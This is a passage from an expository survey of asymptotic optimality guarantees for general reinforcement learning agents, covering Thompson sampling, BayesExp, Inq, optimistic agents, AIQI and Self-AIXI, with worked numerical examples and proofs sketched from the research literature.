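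The true environment also keeps a positive weight. For example, if it starts at 1/2, the probability that its weight ever falls below 1/20 is at most 1/10. After enough time, nearly all of the posterior weight is on a finite set of surviving environments, including the true one. Let w be the lowest weight that any survivor ever has.

Next, the surviving environments' predictions about what the agent will experience converge, because an environment whose predictions kept differing would have lost its posterior weight. The proof measures the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two environments assign to any one event. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins implies that a Bayesian's predictions converge to those of the true environment in this distance, whatever policy the agent follows. Leike and colleagues average the distance between each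 environment and the mixture, using the posterior weights, and show that the expected average goes to zero.

The argument so far shows only on-policy prediction, which AIXI achieves too. Thompson sampling goes further because the agent might follow any survivor's optimal policy. At the start of a round, it draws a given survivor with probability at least w, and draws it twice in a row with probability at least w². If two survivors disagree about the results of that survivor's policy over those two rounds, they also disagree about the results of the agent's own behaviour, by at least w² times as much. With w = 0.05, w² is 0.0025, so once the disagreement about the agent's own future is below 0.000025, the disagreement about any survivor's optimal policy is below 0.01.

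If the optimal policy for each environment in a group has nearly the same value in all of them, then each of these policies is nearly optimal throughout the group. Suppose the optimal policies for the true environment and the drawn one each differ in value by at most 0.01 between the two environments, and the best policy in the true environment is worth 0.70 there. That policy is worth at least 0.69 in the drawn environment. The drawn environment's optimal policy is worth at least as much there, so it is worth at least 0.68 in the true environment. The agent loses at most 0.02 by following it.

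Thompson sampling learns to act optimally even if the agent never identifies the true environment. Several environments can keep their posterior weight forever, as long as they make the same predictions for every policy the agent is still likely to follow.

### What can go wrong between two draws

The last part of the proof is valid at the time step when the agent draws a model, but Leike and colleagues also apply it to later time steps in the round, where it can fail. By then, the agent's actions since the draw may reveal which model it is following, so its probability of following another surviving model's policy is zero instead of at least w². The best plan from that point may be one that the agent never tries.

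A class of two environments shows that this matters. The discount is 0.9 and the tolerance at step t is 1/t, which the algorithm allows. These choices fix in advance when the draws occur. For example, a round that begins at step 10,000 lasts 88 steps. An environment can therefore be built around the timing of the draws.

At the start of each round, the agent chooses a red door or a blue one. The red door gives a reward of either 1 or 0 at once, and then 1/2 per step for the rest of the round. The blue door gives 1/2 per step throughout, but for the last quarter of the round the agent can press a button instead. In the true environment, the red door's immediate reward is 1 with probability 0.506, and the button gives 1 per step. In the rival environment, that probability is 0.494, and the button gives nothing.

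The best choice in the true environment is the red door, because its small advantage comes immediately and the button is 66 steps away. The best choice in the rival environment is the blue door without the button. The agent therefore never presses the button, whichever environment it draws.

The agent can still tell the environments apart by visiting the red door. But suppose the door's advantage or disadvantage is 6/t^(3/4) in a round that begins at step t, so that it shrinks over time. (This gives 0.006 at step 10,000; the earliest rounds can be left uneventful.) The red door remains the best choice in the true environment, because the value of the distant button shrinks just as fast. The evidence from one visit is roughly proportional to the square of the door's advantage, and these squares have a finite sum. So, with probability 1, the rival environment keeps a positive weight forever,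 and the agent keeps drawing it in a positive share of rounds. Each time, the agent ends up behind the blue door and ignores a button that would double its reward. The gap is at least 0.45 when the button becomes available.

Neither the expected gap nor the average gap goes to zero here, so the theorem does not hold for every countable class and every shrinking tolerance. It does hold if the tolerance is fixed, for example at 0.01. More than a hundredth of the discount weight from the start of a round then remains at every step of that round, so the expected gap is always less than 100 times the expected gap at the start, which still goes to zero. Rewards after the first round now matter, but the agent has a positive chance of drawing the same survivor in any number of consecutive rounds, so the survivors must also agree that far ahead.

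A richer class can also prevent the failure. The class of all computable environments contains one where the red door is slightly unfavourable and the button works. If the agent draws that environment, it presses the button and refutes the rival.

### Why the gap does not vanish with probability 1

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, even with a fixed tolerance. Leike and colleagues show this with an example they developed with Stuart Armstrong.

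The agent can earn 1/2 per step by staying at home, or it can enter a corridor, where it earns nothing. A door at the far end leads to a reward of 1 per step, but it opens only after some step k. The class has one environment for each k, plus the true environment, in which the door never opens.

The agent can't rule out that the door has opened since its last visit, so it always has some chance of drawing a model in which the door is open. This chance doesn't shrink until the agent goes to look. The agent therefore walks down the corridor infinitely often with probability 1.

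After the first step into the corridor, the best action is to turn back. This takes one more step without reward, so with a discount of 0.9 the value is 0.9/2 = 0.45. But the agent enters the corridor only when it is following a model whose optimal policy is to go on to the door. It keeps following that policy and goes at least two steps without reward, so its value is at most 0.81/2 = 0.405. On each of infinitely many visits, the agent's value is therefore at least 0.045 below optimal.

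The expected gap can still go to zero because the visits become rare. Each visit rules out every model in which the door should already have opened. The total weight of the models in which it opens later goes to zero, so the chance of a visit in any given round does too.

An agent that drew a new model at every step could abandon a plan halfway through. Leike and colleagues expect such an agent to be strongly optimal under strong assumptions about discounting, but don't prove it. In his thesis, Leike adds that drawing at every step would be very inefficient in practice.

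### Is Thompson sampling weakly optimal?

Optimality in mean doesn't imply weak optimality, which requires the average gap to vanish. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, and the question remained open in Leike's thesis.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues nevertheless cited the 2016 paper as a proof of weak optimality in all computable environments. Their 2020 paper adds an intuitive explanation, that the agent tests clearly inferior policies less and less often, but no proof. They seem to have confused the two definitions.

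Later work has not depended on the answer. Kim and Lee include the 2016 agent in their list of established optimal agents. Wyeth and colleagues use only optimality in mean in their result about games whose rules the players don't know. If every player uses Thompson sampling over a suitable class, the probability that a given player is within ε of the best response to the others goes to 1. Optimality in mean is enough because the result concerns the probability at each step, not the whole course of one game.

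In the two-door example, an agent with a tolerance of 1/t spends a share of its time next to the unused button that does not shrink to zero, so there is a countable class in which it is not weakly optimal.

With geometric discounting and a fixed tolerance, the average gap over the agent's actual history goes to zero. The posterior and the survivors' predictions converge with probability 1, so the gap at the start of a round also goes to zero with probability 1. This limits the expected average gap over the rest of the round. Because all rounds have the same length, the law of large numbers extends the result from the expected average to the actual one. In the corridor example, the agent keeps making its visits, but they take up a vanishing share of its time.

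Cohen and colleagues' description is therefore correct for this version of the agent, although the paper they cite doesn't prove it. It is still unknown whether the description is correct for the 2016 version, which uses a shrinking tolerance and the class of all computable environments.

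## How do BayesExp and Inq use information gain to explore?

BayesExp and Inq explore deliberately, whereas Thompson sampling explores only when it happens to draw a model whose optimal policy tries something new. Each agent calculates how much information it can expect to gain from the best available experiment, and acts like AIXI when that amount is close to zero. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, while Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal but only under a stricter condition on discounting.

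### Why random exploration is not enough

A much simpler method is to take a random action with some small probability and otherwise take the action that looks best. That probability has to shrink over time, because an agent that pulls the wrong arm of the earlier bandit 1% of the time loses about 0.003 per step forever. A natural choice is to explore with probability 1/t at step t, which goes to zero but still leads to infinitely many random actions.

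Cohen and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that this kind of exploration is good enough in Markov decision processes. In general environments, an opportunity may come up too rarely. Their 2020 paper mentions dynamics visible only once every 2ᵗ steps. Suppose a button works only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent presses it at random with probability 1/t at step t. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of working presses is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If the button starts giving reward only at step 1,024, the expected number of rewarded presses is 1/512, so the agent has a more than 99.8% chance of never discovering the reward.

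A slower schedule doesn't solve the problem. If the probability of exploring depends only on the time and goes to zero, there is always some button that works so rarely that the expected number of useful presses is finite.

An agent that misses such a button could still be weakly optimal, because the button matters at so few steps. But random exploration also misses opportunities that are always available. If a plan requires two unusual actions in a row, the agent tries it with a probability of about 1/t² at step t. These probabilities add up to only about 0.001 from step 1,000 onwards. An agent that never tries the plan can lose reward at every step, in which case it is not even weakly optimal.

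Other bandit methods favour actions whose value is still uncertain, but Cohen and colleagues see no obvious way to extend them beyond environments with finitely many states. An agent needs a way to judge which of its many possible plans are worth testing.

### How much an experiment can teach

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about which environment it is in. It is the sum of w log₂(1/w) over all models, where w is a model's current weight. Eight equally likely models have an entropy of 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers are enough to single one out.

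The information gain from an observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before it:

information gain = Σ (new weight) × log₂(new weight / old weight).

Consider environments A and C from the earlier bandit, with a weight of 1/2 each. The right arm pays with probability 2/3 in both, so pulling it teaches the agent nothing. The left arm pays with probability 1/3 in A and always in C. It therefore wins with probability 2/3, and a win raises the weight of C to 3/4 and lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.81. A loss refutes C and leaves no uncertainty. The expected information gain from the left arm is

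1 − 2/3 × 0.81 = 0.46 bits.

This calculation uses Leike's definition of information gain, the drop in entropy. For a single observation, this can differ from the definition that uses the divergence. In the bandit with A and B, a loss that moves the weight of A from 2/3 back to 1/2 makes the agent less certain, so the entropy rises by 0.08 bits, while the divergence is positive. The two definitions agree when averaged over all possible outcomes of an experiment, and the agents in this section use only these averages.

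### The knowledge-seeking agent

Orseau proposed the first knowledge-seeking agent in 2011, to explore its world without rewards from a teacher. *AIXIjs* (2017) adds another motivation, that knowledge is an objective quantity once the model class and prior are chosen, whereas a reward signal is arbitrary.

The 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, as Orseau explained in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

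The entropy-seeking agent, a closely related design, has the same fault because it looks for observations that are hard to predict. Suppose the bandit also has a screen that shows a random digit on request. Each digit has 3.3 bits of entropy and the result of the left arm has only 0.9, so the agent keeps requesting digits. But the digits are random under every model, so they provide no information about which model is true.

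The entropy-seeking agent can also choose badly when observations are noise-free, if the environment may end. Leike gives an example with two equally likely environments. One action reveals which environment is the true one, but with probability 90% the environment ends before the agent sees anything. The other action ends the environment with probability 50% and otherwise always produces the same observation. The agent scores the useful action at 0.43 and the useless one at 0.5, so it chooses the useless one.

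Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with expected information gain. They showed that the resulting agent ignores noise and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where there would be little left to learn. (An agent that doesn't yet know where the traps are may still walk into one.)

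An agent that always follows the most informative plan can learn even about actions it never takes. If its prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the expected information gain from that plan must go to zero. No other plan has a higher expected gain, so the expected gain from every plan goes to zero.

A plan from which the agent expects to learn nothing is one whose results it can already predict. Orseau and colleagues proved an exact version of this. The expected information gain from a plan equals the average divergence between each model's predictions and the mixture's, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The true environment is one of the models in this average. If its weight is w, its own predictions can therefore diverge from the mixture's by at most

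expected information gain / w.

AIXI has a guarantee like this only for the plan it follows. But the knowledge-seeking agent never uses its knowledge to earn reward.

### How BayesExp alternates between learning and earning

Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis from 2013, combined the knowledge-seeking agent with AIXI and called the result BayesExp. In the version that Leike describes, the agent uses a threshold εₜ that falls towards zero, and repeats the following steps:

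1. Find the plan with the highest expected information gain over the next effective horizon, where εₜ is also the tolerance that sets the length of the horizon.
2. If this gain is above εₜ, follow the most informative plan for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and return to step 1.

BayesExp differs from AIXI in the example where the agent stayed put forever because it was 95% sure that leaving would be ruinous. Leaving would reveal the true environment, so the expected information gain equals the entropy of the agent's beliefs, 0.286 bits. If the threshold is 1/√t, it first falls below 0.286 at step 13. BayesExp then starts a burst of exploration, leaves, and receives a reward of 1 per step after the burst. Thompson sampling took 836 steps on average to leave. BayesExp would leave just as early if the ruinous environment were the true one.

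### The information budget

Suppose the agent starts with eight equally likely models and, for now, a fixed threshold of 0.1 bits. It has 3 bits to learn, and each burst has an expected gain of more than 0.1 bits. The expected number of bursts is therefore at most

3 / 0.1 = 30.

This is an expectation under the mixture, which averages over all eight environments, so the expected number of bursts in the true environment could be higher. It is at most 1/w times the expected number under the mixture, where w is the true environment's prior weight. Here w is 1/8, so the limit is 8 × 30 = 240 bursts. The true environment could reach this limit if the other seven led to no bursts.

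The limit can be far higher than the actual number of bursts. If all eight environments were deterministic, any informative burst would rule out at least one model, so there could be at most seven bursts. With random observations, a burst may shift the weights only slightly, or by chance shift them in the wrong direction.

A fixed threshold is not enough, because the agent may stop exploring while its predictions are still poor. If the true environment has a weight of 1/8 in the mixture, an expected gain of 0.1 bits allows the two to diverge in their predictions by up to 0.8 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities they assign to an event can differ by as much as 0.53. With an error that large, the agent would have almost no information about which plan is best. With a threshold of 0.0001 bits, the difference is at most 0.017.

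The threshold εₜ therefore has to fall, but not too fast. The number of bursts before step t is limited by the budget divided by εₜ, and each burst lasts at most one effective horizon.

### Why BayesExp is weakly optimal

Lattimore's theorem, as Leike states it, says that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of the class if two conditions are met. The effective horizon must not shrink as t grows, and the ratio

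(effective horizon at step t with tolerance εₜ) / εₜ

must grow more slowly than t. If the horizon at every fixed tolerance grows more slowly than t, there is always a threshold that falls slowly enough to meet the second condition.

With a discount of 0.9, the threshold 1/√t works, but 1/t falls too fast. In the eight-model example, the agent has explored for at most 24/εₜ horizons in expectation by step t, because the 3-bit budget is multiplied by 8 for the true environment.

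| Step t | Threshold 1/√t | Effective horizon | Limit on expected share of time spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 66 | none (above 100%) |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 132 | 0.3% |

The limit in the table is for the expected share, but weak optimality requires a result that holds with probability 1. Let S be the sum of the expected gains at the start of every burst. The same budget keeps the average of S finite, so S is finite with probability 1. Each burst before step t adds more than εₜ to S, so there are fewer than S/εₜ of them, and the share of time they take up goes to zero.

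Outside the bursts, no plan has an expected gain above εₜ. Because the true environment's weight also stays above some positive level with probability 1, the mixture predicts the results of every plan about as well as the true environment does. With a weight of 1/8 and εₜ = 0.0001, the mixture's value for any plan is within 0.017 of the true value. The Bayes-optimal plan is then at most 0.034 worse than the best one, since the agent may overrate the plan it picks by up to 0.017 and underrate the best one by up to the same amount.

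BayesExp can also lose reward when it is about to interrupt a good plan with a burst, which lowers the value of its policy before the burst begins. This can't happen at a large share of steps, because if bursts were likely to begin soon at that many steps, more of them would begin than the budget allows.

The condition on the horizon matters because without it, a single burst can take up most of the agent's time. Under the discount weights 1/(k(k+1)), a burst that starts at step 1,000 with a tolerance of 0.01 lasts 99,000 steps, which is 99% of all the steps the agent has taken by the time the burst ends. Leike also cites Lattimore's result that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments if the horizon does not grow more slowly than t.

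### A version with a limit on the number of mistakes

The theorem doesn't give the number of bad steps to expect. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives one for a version of BayesExp with a finite class of models and geometric discounting.

Their agent decides when to explore by measuring how far the models' predictions are from the mixture's, rather than by measuring information gain. It compares these predictions under the Bayes-optimal policy and under every policy that is optimal for at least one remaining model. If the largest distance is above a fixed threshold, the agent follows the policy with that distance for a horizon. The agent also keeps a running total of each model's squared distances from the mixture, and drops the model once the total reaches a limit. The true environment's total is unlikely ever to reach the limit.

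Every burst adds at least a fixed amount to some model's total, so there can be at most a fixed number of bursts per model. The hardest part of the proof is again showing that the agent doesn't spend too many steps close to starting a burst.

For eight models and a discount of 0.9, Lattimore and Hutter's formula implies with 95% confidence that the agent's value is more than 0.1 below the optimum on at most about 145 million steps. This is the worst case, and easier environments can take far less time. They also show that no algorithm can improve much on how this limit scales, because for some classes every algorithm needs as many steps, up to constants and one logarithmic factor. For these classes, the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the number of models, even though the entropy is only 3 bits for eight equally likely models and about 10 bits for a thousand.

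### How Inq explores without committing itself

BayesExp can't be strongly optimal in all computable environments because its policy is deterministic. In the corridor from the previous section, it checks the door infinitely often because the threshold keeps falling while the models in which the door has opened since its last visit keep the same total weight. Like Thompson sampling, it doesn't turn back once it has set out, so its value falls at least 0.045 below the optimum each time.

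Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, decides afresh at every step whether to explore. Cohen and colleagues introduced it in 2019. It considers "expeditions" of every length, where an m-step expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over m steps. It can start a new expedition or continue one that it could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with probability

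min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain of the whole expedition },

where η is a positive constant. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. At any step, there are at most m expeditions of length m, one for each possible starting time, so their combined probability is at most 1/(m(m+1)). Over all lengths, these limits add up to 1. Expeditions of 100 steps or more have a combined probability of at most 1%.

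If η is 1, Inq has at least a 28.6% chance at each step of leaving the situation where AIXI stayed stuck with a reward of 0.1 per step, even counting only one-step expeditions. It leaves after three or four steps on average. In the corridor, Inq may take a random step towards the door, but it will then almost certainly turn back, so its value at that moment is close to the best available.

To complete an m-step expedition, Inq has to choose it m times in a row. It chooses a two-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/12 per step, so the chance of choosing it twice in a row is at most 1 in 144. For a ten-step expedition, the chance of choosing it ten times in a row is at most about 1 in 2.6 × 10³⁰. Cohen and colleagues admit that this may seem inefficient, but the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would plummet infinitely often. Inq may also learn the same facts from shorter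 expeditions.

### Why Inq is strongly optimal

The proof uses the information budget again, but now accounts for the chance that Inq doesn't finish an expedition. Suppose an m-step expedition has probability p per step. Inq completes it with probability at least pᵐ, and its expected gain is then at least p/η. Inq's expected information gain over the next m steps is therefore at least pᵐ⁺¹/η. If this exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, the total would exceed any finite budget. So p goes to zero with probability 1.

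With eight equally likely models and η = 1, the budget again limits how often an informative expedition is available. The figures below are upper bounds on the expected number of steps at which the best expedition of a given length offers at least 0.1 bits of information.

| Length of expedition | Lowest probability per step | Limit on the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 69,120 |
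| 10 | 1/1,100 | about 6 × 10³³ |

The limit for one-step expeditions is ten times the 240 bursts of BayesExp, because Inq takes only about one in ten of these opportunities. The limit for ten-step expeditions is useless in practice, but the theorem holds as long as it is finite.

The most informative expedition of each length eventually yields almost no new information, so the mixture learns to predict the results of every plan of that length. The total probability of exploring also goes to zero, because the probability of an expedition of any given length shrinks toward zero and very long expeditions are always unlikely.

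The agent therefore eventually follows the Bayes-optimal policy nearly all the time, with accurate beliefs about the alternatives. With a discount of 0.9, it needs accurate predictions for only 44 steps to estimate any value to within about 0.01. If its probability of exploring is below 0.0001 at each of those steps, the chance that it explores at all during them is less than 0.5%, so exploration reduces its value by less than 0.005.

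Inq can explore forever. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 description of a strongly optimal agent as one that must eventually stop exploring is accurate only for deterministic agents. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists Inq as strongly optimal, BayesExp as weakly optimal and Thompson sampling as optimal in mean.

### Why the horizon must stay bounded

The theorem about Inq requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for each tolerance, the effective horizon stays below some fixed number of steps at every age. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the weights 1/(k(k+1)) don't. Neither does any other discounting whose horizon grows without limit, even if it grows slowly enough for BayesExp.

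The proof shows that the agent's predictions over any fixed number of steps eventually become accurate. This is not enough if the agent has to look further ahead over time. Suppose its error in predicting the next k steps at time t were k/(k + t). For k = 44, the error would fall to about 0.04 by step 1,000 and keep falling. But if the horizon at step t were t steps long, the error over the horizon would always be 1/2.

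Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq is not strongly optimal with a growing horizon. They also suspect, "tenuously", that no agent can be, at least in the class of all computable environments. They left both questions open.

### Learning things that don't matter

Information gain doesn't depend on whether the information helps the agent get reward. Suppose one of the agent's actions opens an encyclopedia with 1,000 yes-or-no facts, one per page, none of which affects reward. If the agent considers both answers to each question equally likely, it gains one bit from every page. BayesExp will read all of them, which takes 1,000 steps without reward, and Inq will keep going back to the book until it has little left to learn there. An agent that never opened the book could be just as close to optimal.

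The 2014 version of BayesExp would not read the encyclopedia, because reading it is not part of the optimal policy for any model. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) proposed a more general remedy, a measure of how much an agent has explored that takes the reward structure into account. This measure leads to a criterion that is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality. Having no information left to gain is sufficient when the horizon is bounded, but the encyclopedia example shows that it is not necessary.

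## Which other agents have such a guarantee?

An optimistic agent explores only by acting on the model that predicts the most reward, until experience refutes that model. It would never open the encyclopedia, because none of its models predicts any reward for reading it. Two other agents differ in what they predict. AIQI predicts its own future rewards and has no model of the environment, while Self-AIXI predicts both the environment and its own actions.

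### How optimism leads to optimal behaviour

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, begin with a finite class of deterministic environments. Their agent repeats three steps:

1. Among the environments that fit the whole history, choose the one with the highest optimal value.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment.
3. Discard every environment that the new observations and rewards contradict. If the chosen one is among them, return to step 1.

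In the earlier bandit with three arms, this agent first pulls arm 3, because the hopeful model predicts a reward of 1 there. It gets 0.2 and discards that model. The true model now predicts the highest reward, 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the gloomy model, so the agent pulls arm 2. It gets 0.7 and discards the gloomy model. Thompson sampling needed about eight draws to eliminate the same two models.

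The agent's observations never contradict the true environment, and they can contradict only finitely many others because the class is finite. After the last contradiction, the chosen environment correctly predicts everything the agent sees, so the agent achieves that environment's optimal value. No remaining environment has a higher optimal value, and the true one is among them, so no policy could do better. The agent is therefore exactly optimal from some step onwards, even if it never learns which environment is true.

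The agent's value can be more than the tolerance below the optimum only when an observation will contradict one of its models within about one effective horizon. With eight models, a discount of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, there are at most seven contradictions and the horizon is 22 steps, so the value is more than 0.1 below the optimum on at most 154 steps. The corresponding limit for BayesExp was about 145 million steps, but it also covers random environments, where a single observation may not rule out any model.

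The limit grows in proportion to the number of models. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) reduces it for environments that consist of separate "laws", each of which predicts part of an observation. For example, if a panel has 20 lights, each always on or always off, there are about a million possible panels but only 40 laws, two for each light. Only 20 of the laws can be false, so the agent faces at most 20 contradictions.

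### Random environments

A random environment rarely makes any history impossible, so the 2012 agent discards a model when the model's probability for the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability that any model gave it. The agent also chooses again, at every step, the model that predicts the most reward.

This rule can discard the true environment by bad luck. In the two-armed bandit with environments A and B, each result changes the odds by a factor of 2. With z = 0.01, the agent discards A once the evidence favours B by a factor of 128. If A is true, the agent has about a 0.8% chance of ever discarding it. With m models, the agent keeps the true environment with probability at least 1 − z(m − 1), and if it does, its gap goes to zero. A smaller z makes the agent more likely to keep the true environment, but it also takes longer to discard wrong models.

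The proof resembles the one for the deterministic case. The predictions of models that are never eliminated converge to those of the true environment about what the agent will experience, so the highest value that any of them predicts is eventually close to the value the agent actually gets.

Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to some infinite classes, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. For any tolerance, finitely many of these processes can approximate all the others.

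### Why the proof fails for all computable environments

In the class of all computable environments, optimism gives the agent no guidance. For any history and any next action, some environment agrees with the history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes that action. An optimistic agent therefore expects the maximum reward from every action, and no matter how many of these environments it rules out, others remain. A better rule for breaking the ties would not make the agent strongly optimal, because the agent would still be deterministic, and Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in this class.

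The agent in the 2015 paper avoids the problem by starting with a short list of environments and adding to it over time. It adds the next environment only if its current models have predicted different rewards for its chosen action on fewer steps than a budget allows. If the budget grows more slowly than t, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of deterministic environments. Sunehag and Hutter state the theorem for an agent that maximizes only its next reward, but explain how to extend it to longer horizons.

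The agent may take a long time to consider its true environment. With a budget of √t, the list has at most 10,000 entries at step 100 million, so if the true environment is the 10,000th entry, the agent cannot consider it before then. Even if the agent acted badly at every step until that point, those steps would make up only about 0.01% of its first trillion.

For countable classes of random environments, the question was still open in 2015. Each new model can differ from the others for an unpredictable number of steps, so the budget no longer guarantees that the share of bad steps goes to zero.

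Optimism can also make AIXI optimal. If the true environment has positive weight and, from some time on, the mixture's optimal value is never below the true optimal value, AIXI's gap goes to zero. This is because AIXI learns the true value of its own policy, which under this condition can't be lower than the optimum in the limit. The condition is strong, though. The agent that stayed put expected 0.1 where it could have earned 1, and because rewards can't exceed 1, its mixture would have had to give success probability 1 to count as optimistic. Sunehag and Hutter relax the condition by letting the agent use whichever of several priors is most optimistic, so only one has to be optimistic at any given time. The priors could come from different universal Turing machines.

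### AIQI predicts returns

Kim and Lee describe AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, as the first "model-free" agent with an asymptotic optimality guarantee in general environments. It estimates the Q-value of each action, which is the value of taking that action now and following its own policy afterwards. It never predicts observations.

At each step, AIQI does the following:

1. For each action, predict the discounted reward over the next H steps (the "return"), rounded down to a multiple of 1/M.
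2. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest expected return. Otherwise, choose an action uniformly at random.

The prediction comes from a Bayes mixture of return-predictors, which the agent updates when it learns the actual return. But it learns this only H steps later, after it has had to make many other predictions. AIQI therefore rotates through N separate mixtures, where N is at least H. The first is used at steps 1, N + 1, 2N + 1 and so on, so the return it last predicted is always known by the time it is used again.

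Under the theorem, for any ε > 0, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically optimal up to a permanent shortfall of at most ε. With a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, for example, τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104 meet the conditions. The proof also covers other discount functions whose weights shrink at least as fast as under some geometric discounting.

The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that each mixture contains the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. This requirement is circular because the policy depends on the mixtures. Kim and Lee point to a known solution that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle answers at random when giving a definite answer would make that answer false.

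### From one-step gaps to the whole gap

AIQI only ever compares single actions, so the proof has to show that this is enough to find good long plans. The one-step gap is the amount the agent could gain by choosing its next action perfectly and then returning to its usual policy. The key lemma is

gap now ≤ one-step gap now + γ × expected gap at the next step.

The expectation assumes that the agent takes the action whose value would improve most if it acted optimally afterwards. Applying the lemma L times gives

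gap now ≤ γᴸ + Σ γˡ × (expected one-step gap l steps ahead),

where l runs from 0 to L − 1.

With the settings above, L is N − H + 1 = 39. Once the predictions have converged, each expected one-step gap is at most 0.006, of which 0.002 comes from random actions and 0.004 from rounding and from ignoring rewards after H steps. With a discount of 0.9, these gaps add up to at most 0.06. The remaining term is 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016, so the whole gap is at most about 0.076.

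The lemma needs accurate predictions along plans the agent would rarely follow. Constant exploration provides them because every sequence of actions keeps a positive probability. With two actions, each always has probability at least 0.0005, so a button that works only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on still gets pressed infinitely often. Exploration with probability 1/t could miss it. But the guaranteed probability of a particular sequence of 39 actions is only about 2 in 10¹²⁹, so the proof gives no useful estimate of how long the agent needs to learn.

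Kim and Lee note that, by Lattimore and Hutter's result, no deterministic policy meets even this softer standard in all computable environments when ε is below 1/4, so meeting it requires some randomness.

### What AIQI can't learn from someone else's history

AIXI is self-optimising, meaning it can take over from another policy and still become optimal if the class allows it. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may fail to do this. In their counterexample, the agent gets reward 1 if it presses button 1 at every step of an episode, and nothing if it starts with button 1 but later presses another. Starting with any other button gives a smaller reward, such as 0.3.

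Suppose the previous policy completed the full sequence in only 15% of the episodes that it started with button 1. AIQI learns from this history that button 1 is worth 0.15 on average, so it prefers another button. A model of the environment would predict that pressing button 1 throughout always gives 1. When AIQI generates its own history, its estimates of an action's value can improve as its later actions improve.

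Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI against an approximation of AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, a simple form of poker and a four-by-four grid. Both agents used context tree weighting, an efficient method of Bayesian sequence prediction. Over eight runs of each experiment, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time on all three tasks, because it did not search through possible futures. The AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The tested version of AIQI set N equal to H, so it was not exactly the agent in the theorem.

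### Self-AIXI predicts its own actions

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, keep AIXI's mixture of environments but remove most of the planning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, also has a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. At each step, it takes the action that would have the highest value if it then behaved as predicted. This action is at least as good as the predicted behaviour, and the agent uses it to update the mixture of policies. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

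The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's value in the Bayes mixture converges in expectation to AIXI's. This does not imply asymptotic optimality, because a false belief can make AIXI itself stay put forever. The theorem requires that Self-AIXI's policy class contain its own policy and that the agent be "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the second condition means that the expected shortfall after trying a different action must be less than 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action, or about 1.11 times for a discount of 0.9.

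A small example shows why a condition like this matters. The agent knows its environment perfectly and earns 1/2 per step at home. It can enter a passage, which takes one step without reward. If it then goes on, it earns 1 per step forever; if it turns back, it loses another step. The best plan is worth 0.9. But suppose the self-model predicts that, once in the passage, the agent would turn back with probability 95%. Entering then seems to be worth

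0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.45) = 0.43,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets at home. The agent never enters, so it never discovers that it would in fact go on. The predicted policy's shortfall is 0.4 at home and 0.52 in the passage, a factor of 1.3, so the condition fails.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes. Kim and Lee consider the assumption unjustified, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes that Self-AIXI must still explore enough. Kim and Lee fix this by adding random actions at a constant rate. If the agent acts at random 1% of the time, it enters the passage by accident after about 200 steps on average, and then almost certainly goes on. With few changes, their proof for AIQI shows that this version is strongly optimal up to ε without the extra condition. The agent's own policy must still be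 in its policy class.

Catt and colleagues also compared AIXI approximations with and without a self-model on five small tasks. The version with a self-model did better on three and about equally well on the other two. Both versions planned by searching through possible futures, and the self-model chose actions only in simulated play, so the experiments don't show how well Self-AIXI would do without planning.

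### The guarantees compared

Every guarantee in the table assumes that the true environment is in the class.

| Agent | Guarantee | Class of environments | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Strong, but not in all computable environments | Classes that allow self-optimising policies, such as countable classes of ergodic Markov decision processes | For these processes, a horizon that grows without bound |
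| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | Tolerance for the length of rounds shrinks to zero in the 2016 theorem, but the two-door example requires a fixed one |
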